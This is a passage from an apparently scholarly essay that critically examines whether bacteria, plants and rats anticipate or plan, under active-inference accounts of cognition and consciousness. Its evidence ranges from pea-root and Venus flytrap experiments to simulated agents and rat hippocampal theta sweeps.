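They also note that automatic regulation can be anticipatory. A person's heart rate can change before an expected emotional event without the person noticing. This fits the view that preparing differs from planning, but they generally associate looking ahead with expected free energy and don't say exactly where automatic preparation belongs. Pezzulo helped write the criterion that Kiverstein and Sims reject, so his later paper is not independent support for that criterion.

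The fourth premise is partly about how to use the word "cognitive". Kiverstein and Sims think that an organism that learns, remembers and makes decisions should count as cognitive whether or not it imagines alternatives. Corcoran and colleagues accept that their allostatic organisms may be much the same as those that others call "minimally cognitive" or "proto-cognitive", but object that these labels don't explain what such organisms lack.

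### Whether evolution did the predicting

Evolution seems to be mainly responsible for anticipation in *E. coli* and yeast. Cells that happened to respond usefully to an early cue left more descendants, which inherited the response. The bacteria in the evolution experiment changed through selection, whereas Pavlov's dogs learned during their own lives, though Tagkopoulos describes the bacterial process as associative learning. Dennett would call such bacteria Darwinian creatures.

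Kiverstein and Sims accept that an organism can become a model of its environment over evolutionary time, and they don't think this makes the model any less the organism's own. They have a point, because an animal born with the ability to compare two foraging patches would still do the comparing itself, even though evolution built the ability. The fact that a response is inherited therefore doesn't rule out cognition.

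An organism can also learn to anticipate without any sign that it compares actions. In 2008 Saigusa and colleagues studied the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which has no neurons. They kept it in warm, humid air and exposed it to three cool, dry spells at hourly intervals. It slowed down during each one, and again when the next was due, although the air had not changed. After this response had faded, a single dry spell brought it back.

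The experimenters chose the timing of the dry spells, so the slime mould must have picked it up during the experiment rather than inherited it. Kiverstein and Sims interpret its behaviour as a choice between continuing to forage and saving resources in case it dries out. But internal chemical rhythms that synchronised with the dry spells might produce the same slowing without a choice. There would be better evidence that the slime mould compares the two options if it stopped slowing down once it had information that slowing would now be harmful, but before slowing had harmed it.

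## Plants and the difficulty of telling anticipation from planning

Like the slime mould, plants have no neurons, but they have even more reason to prepare early, because a plant can't leave poor soil or undo root growth in the wrong direction. Many plants do prepare, for example by changing how they grow when the colour of the light indicates that neighbours will soon shade them. A plant might do this through a fixed response to a cue, preparation timed by an internal rhythm, a learned association between two events, or a comparison of possible actions. Only the last would meet Corcoran and colleagues' criterion for cognition, but the behaviour can look the same in all four cases.

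### Roots that avoid salt

*Predicting green* (Calvo and Friston, 2017) argues that plants act on predictions about the future. Its main example is salt, which damages a plant's cells. Seedlings' roots grow around salty patches and respond less to gravity and light while doing so. Roots kept in the dark avoid moderate salt more strongly than roots in the light, according to *Ensuring robustness in scientific research, split-root assays as an example case*.

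Calvo and Friston add a generative model to these observations. In their model, the plant's body encodes an expectation that salty soil is rare, so salt is surprising. The plant can either revise this expectation and harden its tissues, or turn its root towards soil that fits the expectation. They also claim that plants choose actions that reduce expected future surprise.

Suppose a root's model gives mild soil a probability of 0.9 and salty soil a probability of 0.1. The surprise is 0.11 for mild soil and 2.30 for salty soil. If growing straight on has an 80% chance of leading to salt, its expected surprise is 0.8 × 2.30 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 1.9. If turning has only a 20% chance of leading to salt, its expected surprise is about 0.5. A root that calculated both numbers would turn, but so would a root that bent away from the saltier side without calculating either.

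Calvo and Friston equate expected surprise with average surprise, which makes this difference easy to miss. A plant that stays out of salt has low average surprise regardless of how it does so.

The behaviour of roots around salt is evidence only of a fixed response that depends on several conditions. Calvo and Friston deny that salt avoidance is hard-wired, because the root combines salt with other signals, but the responses to those signals could add up or cancel out. They also argue that plants must foresee changes because they move too slowly to react to them. Slow movement is a good reason to expect natural selection to favour early responses to reliable cues, and Calvo and Friston write that enriching a brain-like model of the surroundings is "effectively outsourced to natural selection". They concede that evidence of how plants implement the theory is "still forthcoming".

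### Roots in changing soil

Peas also seem to anticipate richer soil. *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice* describes an experiment on 360 pea plants, each with two equal roots in separate pots. Some pots received a constant nutrient solution of 0.025, 0.125 or 0.225 grams per litre. In others the concentration rose from the lowest of these levels to the highest, or fell over the same range. Calvo and Friston report that peas grow more roots where nutrients are rising, even when the other patch is richer but constant.

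An improving patch may well be the better one later, but the plants need not have forecast this. *E. coli* responds to rising concentrations using only a short chemical memory. A root would need a longer memory, and evolution could have set how strongly it responds to a rise.

Pea plants also respond to variability in nutrients. Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh split each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level. The level stayed constant in one pot and varied in the other. According to Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* (2016), the plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 or higher.

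Models of how people and animals respond to risk predict this pattern. Suppose a plant needs 5 units of nutrient to thrive. If both pots average 4, the constant pot always falls short, while one that varies between 0 and 8 sometimes provides enough. If both average 8, the constant pot always provides enough, while one that varies between 4 and 12 sometimes falls short.

But roots could produce the same pattern without any comparison of the pots. Imagine that each root grows according to the nutrient around it at the time:

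| Nutrient level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root growth per week | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

At a constant level of 1, a root grows by 1 unit a week. If the level alternates between 0 and 2, it grows by an average of 2, so the variable pot ends up with more roots. At a constant level of 3, a root grows by 6 units a week, but if the level alternates between 2 and 4, it averages only 5. The preference reverses, although neither root has any information about the other pot.

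Nobody knows whether peas work like this. Kacelnik said that the team did not yet know how plants sense variance, and he did not conclude that plants are intelligent in the way animals are. It would help to change only one pot and see whether root growth in the other changes. No change would mean that the plant isn't comparing the pots, but a change could mean either that the roots are comparing them or that they are competing for the same supply of sugar. Until someone separates these possibilities, a fixed response is enough to explain the result.

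### How a flytrap counts

The Venus flytrap catches insects with hinged leaves that have touch-sensitive hairs. A touch produces an electrical signal, and two signals within about 20 seconds normally close the trap, although *A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation* reports that one touch can be enough.

The trapped insect then sets off more signals as it struggles. Böhm, Scherzer and colleagues recorded an average of 63 signals in the first hour after a trap caught a cricket (*The Venus Flytrap Dionaea muscipula Counts Prey-Induced Action Potentials*, 2016). They also touched the hairs themselves, up to 60 times, and measured gene activity four hours after the first touch. Two signals activated a hormone pathway, and about five switched on genes for digestive enzymes. With between 5 and 60 signals, the activity of a gene for absorbing sodium increased by up to 60 times.

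Waiting for more touches before starting digestion helps a Venus flytrap avoid making enzymes for something that isn't food, since a falling twig doesn't go on struggling. But this counting needs only a substance that builds up and fades. Suppose each touch adds 1 unit of a substance that halves every 20 seconds, and the trap closes at 1.5 units. Two touches ten seconds apart bring the total to about 1.7 and close the trap, while two touches a minute apart bring it to only about 1.1. The plant could count the touches that start digestion with a substance that fades more slowly.

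Böhm and colleagues also started digestion without any touches by spraying the hormone on open traps, which slowly closed and released digestive fluid. When they blocked the hormone's action, even 60 signals had no significant effect on the genes. These results fit a fixed chain from touch to hormone to digestion, in which the trap need not compare digesting with reopening.

### Peas in a maze

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, tested whether peas could learn that moving air predicts light. They placed 45 seedlings in the dark, each at the base of a Y-shaped tube. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew down one arm for 90 minutes. A blue light came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. The light was always on the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and on the opposite arm for others. The fan and light moved between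 sessions, so only the fan indicated where the light would appear.

On the fourth day, 26 seedlings received the fan without light, placed so that it indicated the arm that had not been lit most recently. The other 19 received neither fan nor light, and all grew towards the arm that had been lit most recently. Of the seedlings with the fan, 62% of the same-arm group and 69% of the opposite-arm group grew into the arm it indicated.

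The difference from the untreated seedlings was statistically significant, but it doesn't establish learning. If the fan merely disrupted growth towards the last light, about half the seedlings would have ended up in the indicated arm by chance. In the experiment 17 of 26 did, and chance alone would produce 17 or more about one time in twelve. An earlier check with lights on both arms had found that the fan neither attracted nor repelled seedlings, but that check could not detect disruption.

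Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and had them scored by an observer with no other part in the work. Among the 203 plants counted in the main groups, the fan made no significant difference. But the seedlings without the fan grew only slightly more often towards the last light, so there was just a weak tendency for learning or disruption to change. Markel also excluded about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

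Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) replied in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that Markel's light was not a suitable stimulus, because conditioning requires a stimulus that reliably produces a response. In their own second experiment, seedlings trained at the wrong time of their daily cycle had neither grown reliably towards the light nor shown signs of learning. Gagliano and colleagues suspected that stray light had disrupted the response of Markel's plants, which stood close together in a small cabinet.

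In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Markel replied that the light inside each maze was much brighter than any stray light. The original result was more surprising. Every untreated pea in the first experiment had grown towards a light that had shone for an hour and gone off long before, whereas in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that biologists often study, bending has barely begun after an hour of light.

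Gagliano and colleagues are right that Markel's experiment was a weak test of learning. But it was a reasonable test of whether their method works in another laboratory, and the method did not work there. Markel used a different variety of pea and does not rule out that peas can learn, but learned association in peas remains unproven.

Newer evidence suggests that plants can learn a schedule. Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, repeatedly gave *Mimosa* plants two days with light followed by one without. After some weeks, the plants moved more in the dark hours before a day with light than before a day without it. The experimenters also varied the length of the days and concluded that the plants tracked the number of light periods. If so, the plants learned when to prepare, but they could have done so without comparing moving with staying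 still. *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* reports that tomato plants learned to associate ultrasound with drought, though the study measured gene activity, not growth.

### What would show that a plant compares actions

Even if seedlings learned reliably in the maze, this would show only that the fan had come to guide their growth, not that they considered what growing into either arm would lead to.

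In *"Feature Detection" vs. "Predictive Coding" Models of Plant Behavior* (2016), Calvo and two colleagues proposed experiments to distinguish prediction from hard-wired responses. Calvo and Friston suggest, for instance, that a plant's electrical activity should fade as a stimulus repeats and return when the stimulus fails to arrive. That would be good evidence that the plant had predicted the stimulus, but not that it predicts the results of its own actions.

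Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, argue that plants only follow trails of stimuli, and contrast them with spiders in an experiment. From the top of a cylinder, a spider could see prey on one of two perches. To reach it, the spider had to climb down, losing sight of it, and follow a roundabout path of bent poles. The spiders had never seen the apparatus, and clear plastic sealed in the prey's scent. They usually took the correct path two to four times as often as the wrong one.

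The *Mimosa* plants moved before the light arrived, so they were not following a trail of light, but this does not show that they were planning. A better test would change the outcome of an action without letting the plant try the action again. Suppose a pea learned that the left arm of a maze led to soil with one harmless chemical and the right arm to soil with another. Away from the maze, experimenters would then expose it to the left-hand chemical together with salt. If it grew to the right on its return, before meeting either chemical, it would have combined two things it had learned separately: that the left arm leads to the first chemical, and that soil containing that chemical is now likely to be harmful.

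A chain of simple associations, from the left arm to the chemical to the salt, might still explain this. The case that the pea compares options would be stronger if it went left again once the right-hand chemical came to signal something even worse. None of the experiments on roots, flytraps or pea seedlings tests for this.

### Whether plants are conscious

Some researchers argue that plants feel, which is different from arguing that they plan. The botanist Lincoln Taiz and seven colleagues rejected the claim about feeling in *Plants neither possess nor require consciousness* (Taiz, Alkon and colleagues, 2019). They rely on Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt's hypothesis that consciousness requires a brain of a certain complexity, which only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (such as octopuses) have. In UC Santa Cruz's *Plants don't think, they grow*, Taiz adds that a brain uses a lot of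 energy and would give a plant no advantage.

Mallatt and colleagues, including Taiz, respond to twelve claims for plant consciousness. They accept that electrical signals travel through plants, but say nobody has found the extensive two-way signalling that accompanies consciousness in brains. They also argue that learning by association doesn't imply feeling, since a rat's spinal cord can learn this way even when it is cut off from the brain.

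In 2023 Calvo and the philosopher Miguel Segundo-Ortin argued that scientists should take the possibility of plant sentience seriously and investigate it as rigorously as they do in animals. They have a point, because the fact that consciousness depends on brains in animals doesn't prove that nothing else could produce it. But that possibility isn't evidence that plants feel, and flexible growth is only weak evidence if fixed responses can explain it.

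Other evidence has similar problems. *Plant cognition after Darwin* (2026) discusses the finding that anaesthetics affect plants, which resembles evidence researchers have used to argue for sentience in fish. But an anaesthetic could stop a plant moving by blocking its electrical signals, whether or not the plant had felt anything before. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* places conscious activity in the growing tips. Mallatt and colleagues had already objected to the idea of a brain in the root tip, because cells keep moving out of that region. In maize, all the cells there are replaced about every 4.7 hours. This turnover is a problem for a brain that depends on stable connections, though a pattern of activity might survive it.

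According to *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, the wider dispute about plant intelligence is mainly over interpretation. Both sides accept that a wounded *Arabidopsis* sends waves of calcium to distant organs, which then prepare their defences, but they disagree about whether to call this cognition. That description seems right for wounds, though the dispute over peas is partly about which way the seedlings grow. *Understanding otherness* recounts a separate exchange over whether advocates of plant intelligence had misused historical sources, in which Calvo and colleagues agreed that the field needs more empirical evidence.

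Plants might also be able to feel without being able to plan. *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, a paper on a nineteenth-century defender of plant sentience, suggests that cognition and consciousness may be distinct systems and that plants could have feeling without higher cognition. *Plant emotion revisited* instead attributes to plants emotional processes that do not require awareness.

Friston proposes that a vegan is conscious because she can model the results of her actions. On this view, her vegetables would be conscious too if plants chose their actions by predicting the results. The experiments on salt and nutrients don't show that plants choose in that way, so he doesn't have to accept that vegetables are conscious.

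## Comparing possible actions before acting

Corcoran and colleagues take counterfactual inference to mark the start of cognition. A pea plant would be using it if it grew left because it had worked out what lay to the right, but no experiment has found a plant doing this. Programmers can build agents that use counterfactual inference, but it is much harder to show that an animal does.

### Recognising a song and choosing a singer

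In Corcoran and colleagues' birdsong example, a bird with hierarchical depth can recognise a neighbour's song and so predict how it will continue, but the bird's own actions play no part in this prediction.

To choose between two singers by comparing what it would hear from each, the bird needs a model that also includes a variable for its own actions. Temporal depth adds this variable. A bird without it might still turn towards the louder singer by reflex, so the turn alone is not evidence of a comparison.

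The word "temporal" can mislead here. *Deep temporal models and active inference* (Friston, Rosch and colleagues, 2017) uses "deep temporal" to describe hierarchical depth, in which a model's levels change at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. The paper's simulated reader has both kinds of depth, because it also chooses where to look next based on what it expects to find out.

### Sun and shade in possible worlds

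A fact about what the bird would have heard from the neighbour it ignored is counterfactual, because it concerns something that did not happen. According to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, the counterfactual "if it had rained, the match would have stopped" is true, roughly, if the match stops in the rainy possible worlds most similar to the actual one.

Corcoran and colleagues adapt this analysis to active inference. They treat a possible world as one way of setting a model's parameters. The agent simulates, without needing language, what it would sense if it followed a given policy in that world.

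Their example is an imaginary bacterium that can sense light and lives where sunshine may dry up patches of nutrient. Tumbling is risky in a world with a lot of scattered sunlight, because the new heading may lead into the sun, and safer in a shadier world. If the actual world seems more like the sunny one, a bacterium in the shade should tumble only when its nutrient supply is nearly gone. The minimal creature from earlier in their paper would tumble as soon as the nutrient supply began to fall.

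Suppose tumbling leads to a good patch with probability 0.2 in the sunny world and 0.6 in the shady one, while staying on course leads to one with probability 0.4 in both. If the bacterium assigns the sunny world a probability of 0.7, tumbling has a 32% chance of success (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6), so it should stay on course. If it assigns the sunny world a probability of 0.3, tumbling has a 48% chance and is the better choice. The bacterium can switch as soon as its evidence about the light changes, without first trying either action.

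The agent might do better still by first finding out whether its world is sunny or shady, then staying on course if it is sunny and tumbling if it is shady. Starting from a 70% chance of sun, knowing this would give it a 46% chance of success, compared with 40% if it stayed on course regardless. A quick check of the light is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of success by less than six percentage points. Such a check is an epistemic action, and an agent can plan one only if it can predict how the information would affect what it does next or how certain it becomes.

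The language of possible worlds adds less to this account than it might seem to. Lewis and Stalnaker were mainly interested in worlds that we know are not actual, whereas the bacterium doesn't know which of its two worlds it is in. Ordinary probabilities are enough to represent this uncertainty, and Corcoran and colleagues suggest that similarity between worlds might amount to how well the evidence supports a model. The action is the counterfactual part of the example, since the bacterium cannot both tumble and stay on course. Lewis and Stalnaker's analysis fits better when an agent looks back and considers how things would have gone if it had chosen differently, which Corcoran and colleagues also count as counterfactual inference.

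### Scoring two patches

The bacterium above needed only the chances of success. Expected free energy, the score that active inference uses for policies, also takes account of how informative the outcomes would be. In the form that Friston and colleagues give in their 2023 paper on intentional behaviour, when there is nothing left to learn about the model itself, the score for a policy *u* is:

*G*(*u*) = *D*[*Q*(*o* | *u*) ‖ *P*(*o*)] − E[ln *Q*(*o* | *s*, *u*)]

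*o* is a future outcome, *s* is the hidden state that produces it, *Q* is what the agent predicts, and *P*(*o*) is what it prefers. E is an average over the states and outcomes the agent expects. Lower scores are better. The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, measures how uncertain the outcome would be even if the agent knew the hidden state.

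Suppose a forager prefers to find food with probability 0.9. In patch A, food comes and goes at random, so a visit yields food 80% of the time whatever state the patch is in. Patch B is either full or empty, with equal probability, and a visit always reveals which. For patch A, the calculation is:

risk = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044

ambiguity = −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.500

For patch B, the risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. The ambiguity is zero because the hidden state fixes the outcome.

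| | Chance of food | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| Patch B | 0.5 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

The forager should go to A if only risk counts, but B is narrowly better on the full score. If the forager turns scores into probabilities with the function σ, as a sentient agent does, it chooses B about 51% of the time using the full score and A about 61% of the time using risk alone.

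The reason B wins is clearer if we split the same score differently, into an expected cost minus an expected gain in information. For A, the cost is 0.545 and the gain is zero, because finding or not finding food gives no information about the state of the patch. For B, the cost is much higher, at 1.204, but a visit reveals which of two equally likely states is the true one, a gain of ln 2, or 0.693.

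The information may be useful later. If B turns out to be full and stays full, its score on the next trip falls to 0.105, and the forager should go back to B. If B is empty, its score rises to 2.303, and A is clearly better. But the formula counts information equally even when the forager can never use it. On its last trip before hibernating, the forager would still lean towards B, which looks like a mistake for an animal that only needs a meal, since A is more likely to feed it.

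"Risk" is also an odd name for the first term. A patch certain to provide food would have a risk of 0.105, worse than A's 0.044, because the forager's preference is a distribution to match rather than a quantity to maximise. Adding ambiguity reverses the ranking, because the certain patch has none and its total stays at 0.105, far better than A's 0.545.

According to Friston and colleagues in 2017, an agent that minimises expected free energy explores while it has something to learn and then pursues its preferences, without anyone having to balance the two. In the case of the patches, though, whoever writes down the forager's preferences still sets the balance between exploring and eating by choosing how strong those preferences are. If the forager prefers food with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, A's total becomes 0.93 and B's becomes 1.61, so the forager goes to A.

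### Working backwards from a goal

Scoring every policy takes a lot of computation when a goal is many moves away. Three possible actions at each step give 59,049 sequences of ten steps. Backward induction avoids most of this work by starting from the goal.

Imagine a forager in a clearing that wants to reach the far bank of a river. From the clearing, it can walk to the near bank, where it can see the far side but cannot cross. Or it can enter a wood that leads to a bridge. It works backwards as follows:

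1. It can reach the far bank in one move from the bridge.
2. It can reach the bridge in one move from the wood.
3. It can reach the wood in one move from the clearing, where it is now.

The far bank is therefore three moves away, and the forager's next location must be within two moves of it, which rules out the near bank but not the wood. The penalty *H*, which distinguishes intentional from sentient behaviour in the 2023 paper, is large for walking to the near bank. The forager then enters the wood and repeats the procedure. It needs only a list of possible moves, and it still uses expected free energy to choose between actions that *H* has not ruled out.

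A sentient forager that looked one move ahead and liked the sight of the far bank would walk to the near bank and stay there. If it looked three moves ahead, it could find the bridge without working backwards. The intentional forager also differs in that its goal is a location rather than a sensation. Friston and colleagues combine such a goal with an efficient way to reach it, but an agent could in principle have either without the other.

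### Pong, a maze and the Tower of Hanoi

The agent in the Pong simulation started with almost no information about the game, not even what its sensors meant or that it controlled the paddle. It had 30 sensors, one for each square of a court five squares wide and six high. When it missed the ball, all its sensors received random input, like the noise that experimenters gave the neurons in the dish.

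Friston and colleagues ran the simulation for 512 steps, or about two minutes of game time. The agent missed every ball until around step 150, then began making short rallies of up to seven hits. Nobody rewarded it for hitting the ball. It had learned that misses were highly ambiguous, because they led to unpredictable sensations, so it chose movements that avoided them.

On a court eight squares wide and four high, the ball had further to travel sideways and came back sooner. The agent took about twice as long to learn, and its rallies never exceeded four hits. It tried to avoid a miss only when the miss was imminent, and by then the paddle was often too far away. A second agent's goal was to reach the states in which it hit the ball. It managed rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after about three minutes.

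This comparison is imperfect because the results for the first agent cover only two minutes, so there is nothing to compare with the second agent's fluent play in the third minute. The second agent also differed from the first in having both a goal and a method of working backwards from it. Some of the improvement may have come simply from being told to hit the ball.

In the maze, the agent could sense only whether its present square was allowed or forbidden, and a forbidden square was unpleasant, like a mild shock to the foot. For 256 steps it had no destination and explored efficiently, visiting new squares before returning to old ones, because each unvisited square offered information about the maze. When it then received a destination, it took a short cut across a forbidden square if its dislike of them was weak, but followed a permitted route of about 20 steps if the dislike was strong.

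The last task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which an agent moves four coloured balls between three towers to match one of 360 possible arrangements. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem, and both evaluated only their next move. The first agent preferred the sensations that the target would produce. It could often make the balls look more like the target one move at a time, so it solved problems that needed up to four moves, but it failed whenever the solution took five or more. The second agent had the target arrangement itself as a goal and worked backwards from it. It solved all 100 problems, including some that needed eight moves or more.

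These results show that backward induction is effective when an agent has an exact goal and reliable knowledge of which moves are possible, as these agents did by the time they used it. Friston and colleagues accept that the method needs both, and conclude that a baby could not "by definition" act intentionally, because it lacks a precise enough model. Most people would say that a baby reaching for a toy intends to get it, so "intentional", like "sentient", is a technical term here.

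The paper also states that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour. Its simulations compare active inference agents only with each other, so they do not test this claim. The paper acknowledges that some forms of reinforcement learning also simulate possible futures before acting. These forms differ from active inference mainly in how they represent what the agent wants.

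The culture of real neurons produced short rallies after a few minutes but never fluent play. Friston and colleagues suggest that its behaviour may therefore have been sentient but not intentional. The claim that it was not intentional seems reasonable, although poor play could have many causes. The claim that it was sentient is weaker. An agent that plans can produce short rallies, but so might a network that had merely learned to link the ball's position to the paddle's direction. To tell them apart, experimenters could reverse the controls or change what follows a miss, and see whether the culture adjusts before it has had time to learn a new link.

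### Rats that pause at a fork

The best-known evidence that an animal compares possible actions comes from rats in mazes. A rat that reaches a fork sometimes stops and looks one way and then the other before going on. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seems to try out the options without taking them.

Rats do this mostly when they have something to work out. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) found in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* that healthy rats looked back and forth more before they had located a reward than afterwards. In an experiment by Steiner and Redish, described in *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony*, the behaviour appeared when the experimenters moved the reward from one arm of a T-shaped maze to the other.

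A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that usually fire when the animal is in a particular location. While a rat pauses at a fork, the cells for places along one arm may fire in order, followed by the cells for places along the other. Researchers have also recorded signs of expected reward at the same time in another brain region, the ventral striatum. Comparing two actions would require both a representation of where each one leads and an estimate of what it is worth.

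Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, treat the sweep of activity as an epistemic action performed inside the brain. Their simulated rat chooses between plans such as "go left" and "pause, then go left". Pausing delays the reward but lets the rat retrieve memories of recent trials, which reduces its uncertainty about where the reward is. Plans with a pause score better at first, lose their advantage as the rat grows confident, and regain it when the reward moves.

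The simulation reproduces the pattern in real rats, but its designers gave the agent the ability to learn something by pausing, so it shows only that pausing would be sensible for a rat that deliberates. A rat might also hesitate because two habits of similar strength conflicted, which would be most common early in training and after the reward moved. Pezzulo and colleagues report a finding that is harder to explain by competing habits. In mazes with several forks, rats pause at the last one, where a wrong turn means going all the way round again, and not at earlier ones, where a mistake is easy to correct.

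In a study by Bett and colleagues, damage to the hippocampus made rats less accurate when the location of the reward kept changing. This could be because the rats needed the sweeps to decide, or because they needed the hippocampus only to remember where the reward had been.

### What the sweeps represent

Sweeps also occur while a rat is running. They follow the theta rhythm, a wave of activity in the hippocampus that repeats about eight times a second. During each cycle, the active place cells represent a path that starts near the rat and runs ahead of it. As a rat approaches a fork, successive sweeps can alternate between the left and right arms. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* reports that the representation of alternative locations can persist over many cycles. The paper presents such patterns as evidence that the hippocampus represents possibilities as well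 as replaying experience.

Sweeps in the entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, may provide an explanation that doesn't involve comparing actions. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, showed that these sweeps alternate between left and right even in open spaces with no fork. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* proposes a simple mechanism. Neurons that have just fired briefly become less responsive, so a sweep to the left makes the next one more likely to go right.

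In *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) tested whether this rhythm could be mistaken for planning. They simulated sweeps that pointed 20 degrees to the left or right of a rat's heading and ignored the walls of the maze. They then used a standard method to infer the location the simulated place cells represented. The method could return only places the rat had visited, so it turned the straight sweeps into apparent journeys down the left and right arms.

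Nakano and colleagues also analysed recordings from a real rat in an M-shaped maze. Its sweeps alternated as it approached the fork, but they also alternated on the way back, when the correct turn was always the same, and at corners where there was only one way to go. Matching activity in and around the entorhinal cortex preceded the sweeps by roughly 35 milliseconds. They stress that these data come from a single animal, but alternation at a corner with one exit is hard to interpret as comparing options.

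The rest of the evidence is mixed. In an earlier study by Kay and colleagues, the sweeps did not predict which arm the rat would take. Nakano and colleagues also cite two experiments in which rats chose no worse when the brain region that paces the theta rhythm was disrupted as they ran towards the fork. But *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that slower activity, in patterns lasting a whole run, predicted the rat's turn well above chance while it was still on the shared central path. Some rats may therefore have largely decided before they reached the fork.

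The rat may still use the sweeps. An automatic left-right scan could supply useful information to whatever part of the brain makes the decision, much as a person can move their eyes by habit and still find what they are looking for. An automatic rhythm also doesn't explain why rats stop and look around more when a reward has moved.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, studied five rats in a maze of 61 hexagonal platforms. A rat waited on one platform until two neighbouring ones rose, then stepped onto one of them. Because the rat often faced or moved away from the goal, the researchers could separate the goal's direction from the direction of travel. Across 137,651 sweeps, hippocampal activity tended to point towards the remembered goal whichever way the rat was facing or moving. In the four rats that learned a new goal location,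 the sweeps shifted towards it.

The sweeps were also more closely aligned with the goal before correct choices than before incorrect ones, after the researchers allowed for distance. The study had only five rats, and the difference was statistically significant but not by a wide margin (*p* = 0.03). Yu and colleagues conclude that the sweeps support planning, but note that researchers would have to interfere with the sweeps to show that they cause better choices.

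Their result is good evidence that a rat represents a goal it cannot currently reach directly, but weaker evidence that it compares its options. The researchers measured these sweeps before the rat knew which two platforms would rise, so it could not yet have been comparing them. To choose between them later, the rat would only need something like a compass that pointed to the goal, and could step onto whichever platform lay closer to that direction.

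Nakano and colleagues propose a maze shaped like an F, with both arms on the same side of the central path. If the sweeps alternated between the two arms, a fixed left-right rhythm could not explain the alternation. If the sweeps did not alternate, and rats found this maze harder than a T-shaped one, that would suggest the rhythm normally helps them choose.

A more direct test of comparison would be to change the reward in one arm, then disrupt only the sweeps down that arm while the rat pauses. If the rat uses the sweeps to compare the arms, it should choose as though it had no up-to-date information about that arm, but still respond correctly to changes in the other.

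## The case for placing consciousness at planning

A rat that compares the two arms of a fork before choosing one meets Corcoran and colleagues' criterion for cognition, but they don't claim that the comparison feels like anything to the rat. Friston goes further in a 2018 essay, where he proposes that consciousness is "nothing more than inference about *my* future", meaning inference about what I could do and what would follow. He calls his answer polemical and says it remains to be seen whether the idea is useful.

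### Friston's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. We can describe anything that persists as inferring the causes of what it senses.
2. Consciousness must therefore be a process of inference too, but not all inference is conscious.
3. The consequences of an action come after it, so a system can infer them only if it has a model of the future.
4. A system with such a model selects the action with the least surprising expected outcome. This gives its behaviour a purpose and makes it an agent.
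5. Agents of this kind are conscious, because they have beliefs about what it is like to act.

The argument starts with the free energy principle. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) say we can model any separate thing "as if it were inferring" the causes of what affects it. If so, consciousness is inference only in the sense that digestion is too.

Friston uses natural selection as an example of inference that probably isn't conscious. Suppose half the moths in a wood are dark and half are pale, and the dark ones are three times as likely to survive. Three-quarters of the survivors will be dark. Similarly, a scientist who started with two equally probable hypotheses and then saw evidence three times as likely under one of them would give that one a probability of 75%. Selection therefore works like Bayesian inference about which moths suit the wood. But it acts on moths that already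 exist, whereas a conscious system, in Friston's view, simulates several futures internally and selects among them. He excludes viruses on similar grounds.

The examples of natural selection and viruses don't show that consciousness depends on planning. Most people would agree that neither is conscious, but both also lack brains, sense organs and feelings, so almost any theory of consciousness would exclude them.

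The third step is sound. Friston adds that such a model must also cover some of the past, since it has to place the present within a stretch of time. But the step applies only to planners, and a flytrap can act effectively without inferring any consequences.

Friston supports the fourth step by arguing that a system could not exist if its actions did not minimise surprise. At most, this shows that creatures that survive tend to keep surprise low, and even a creature with a model of the future might do so by habit.

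### From agency to experience

The fifth step of the argument moves from agency to experience with the phrase "beliefs about what it is like to act". In Friston's glossary, a belief is a probability distribution. A forager's belief about what it is like to go left might be an 80% chance of finding food and a 20% chance of finding none. But "what it is like" normally refers to experience, and a spreadsheet can hold the same probabilities, presumably without experiencing anything.

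Friston's best support for placing consciousness at planning comes from medicine. People under anaesthesia or in a coma show at most reflexes, which deal only with the present. Friston suggests that their models have lost temporal thickness, his term for how far a model extends into the future and past. He also notes that researchers test barely responsive patients for awareness by asking them to imagine an activity such as playing tennis. A patient who can do this is very probably conscious. However, a patient who felt pain but could not follow the instruction would fail the test, so it can't show that consciousness requires imagining actions.

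He also argues that an unconscious version of himself could not ask why physical processes give rise to experience, because asking this requires "what if" thinking. That may be true, but a dog presumably can't ask the question either, and that doesn't mean it feels nothing.

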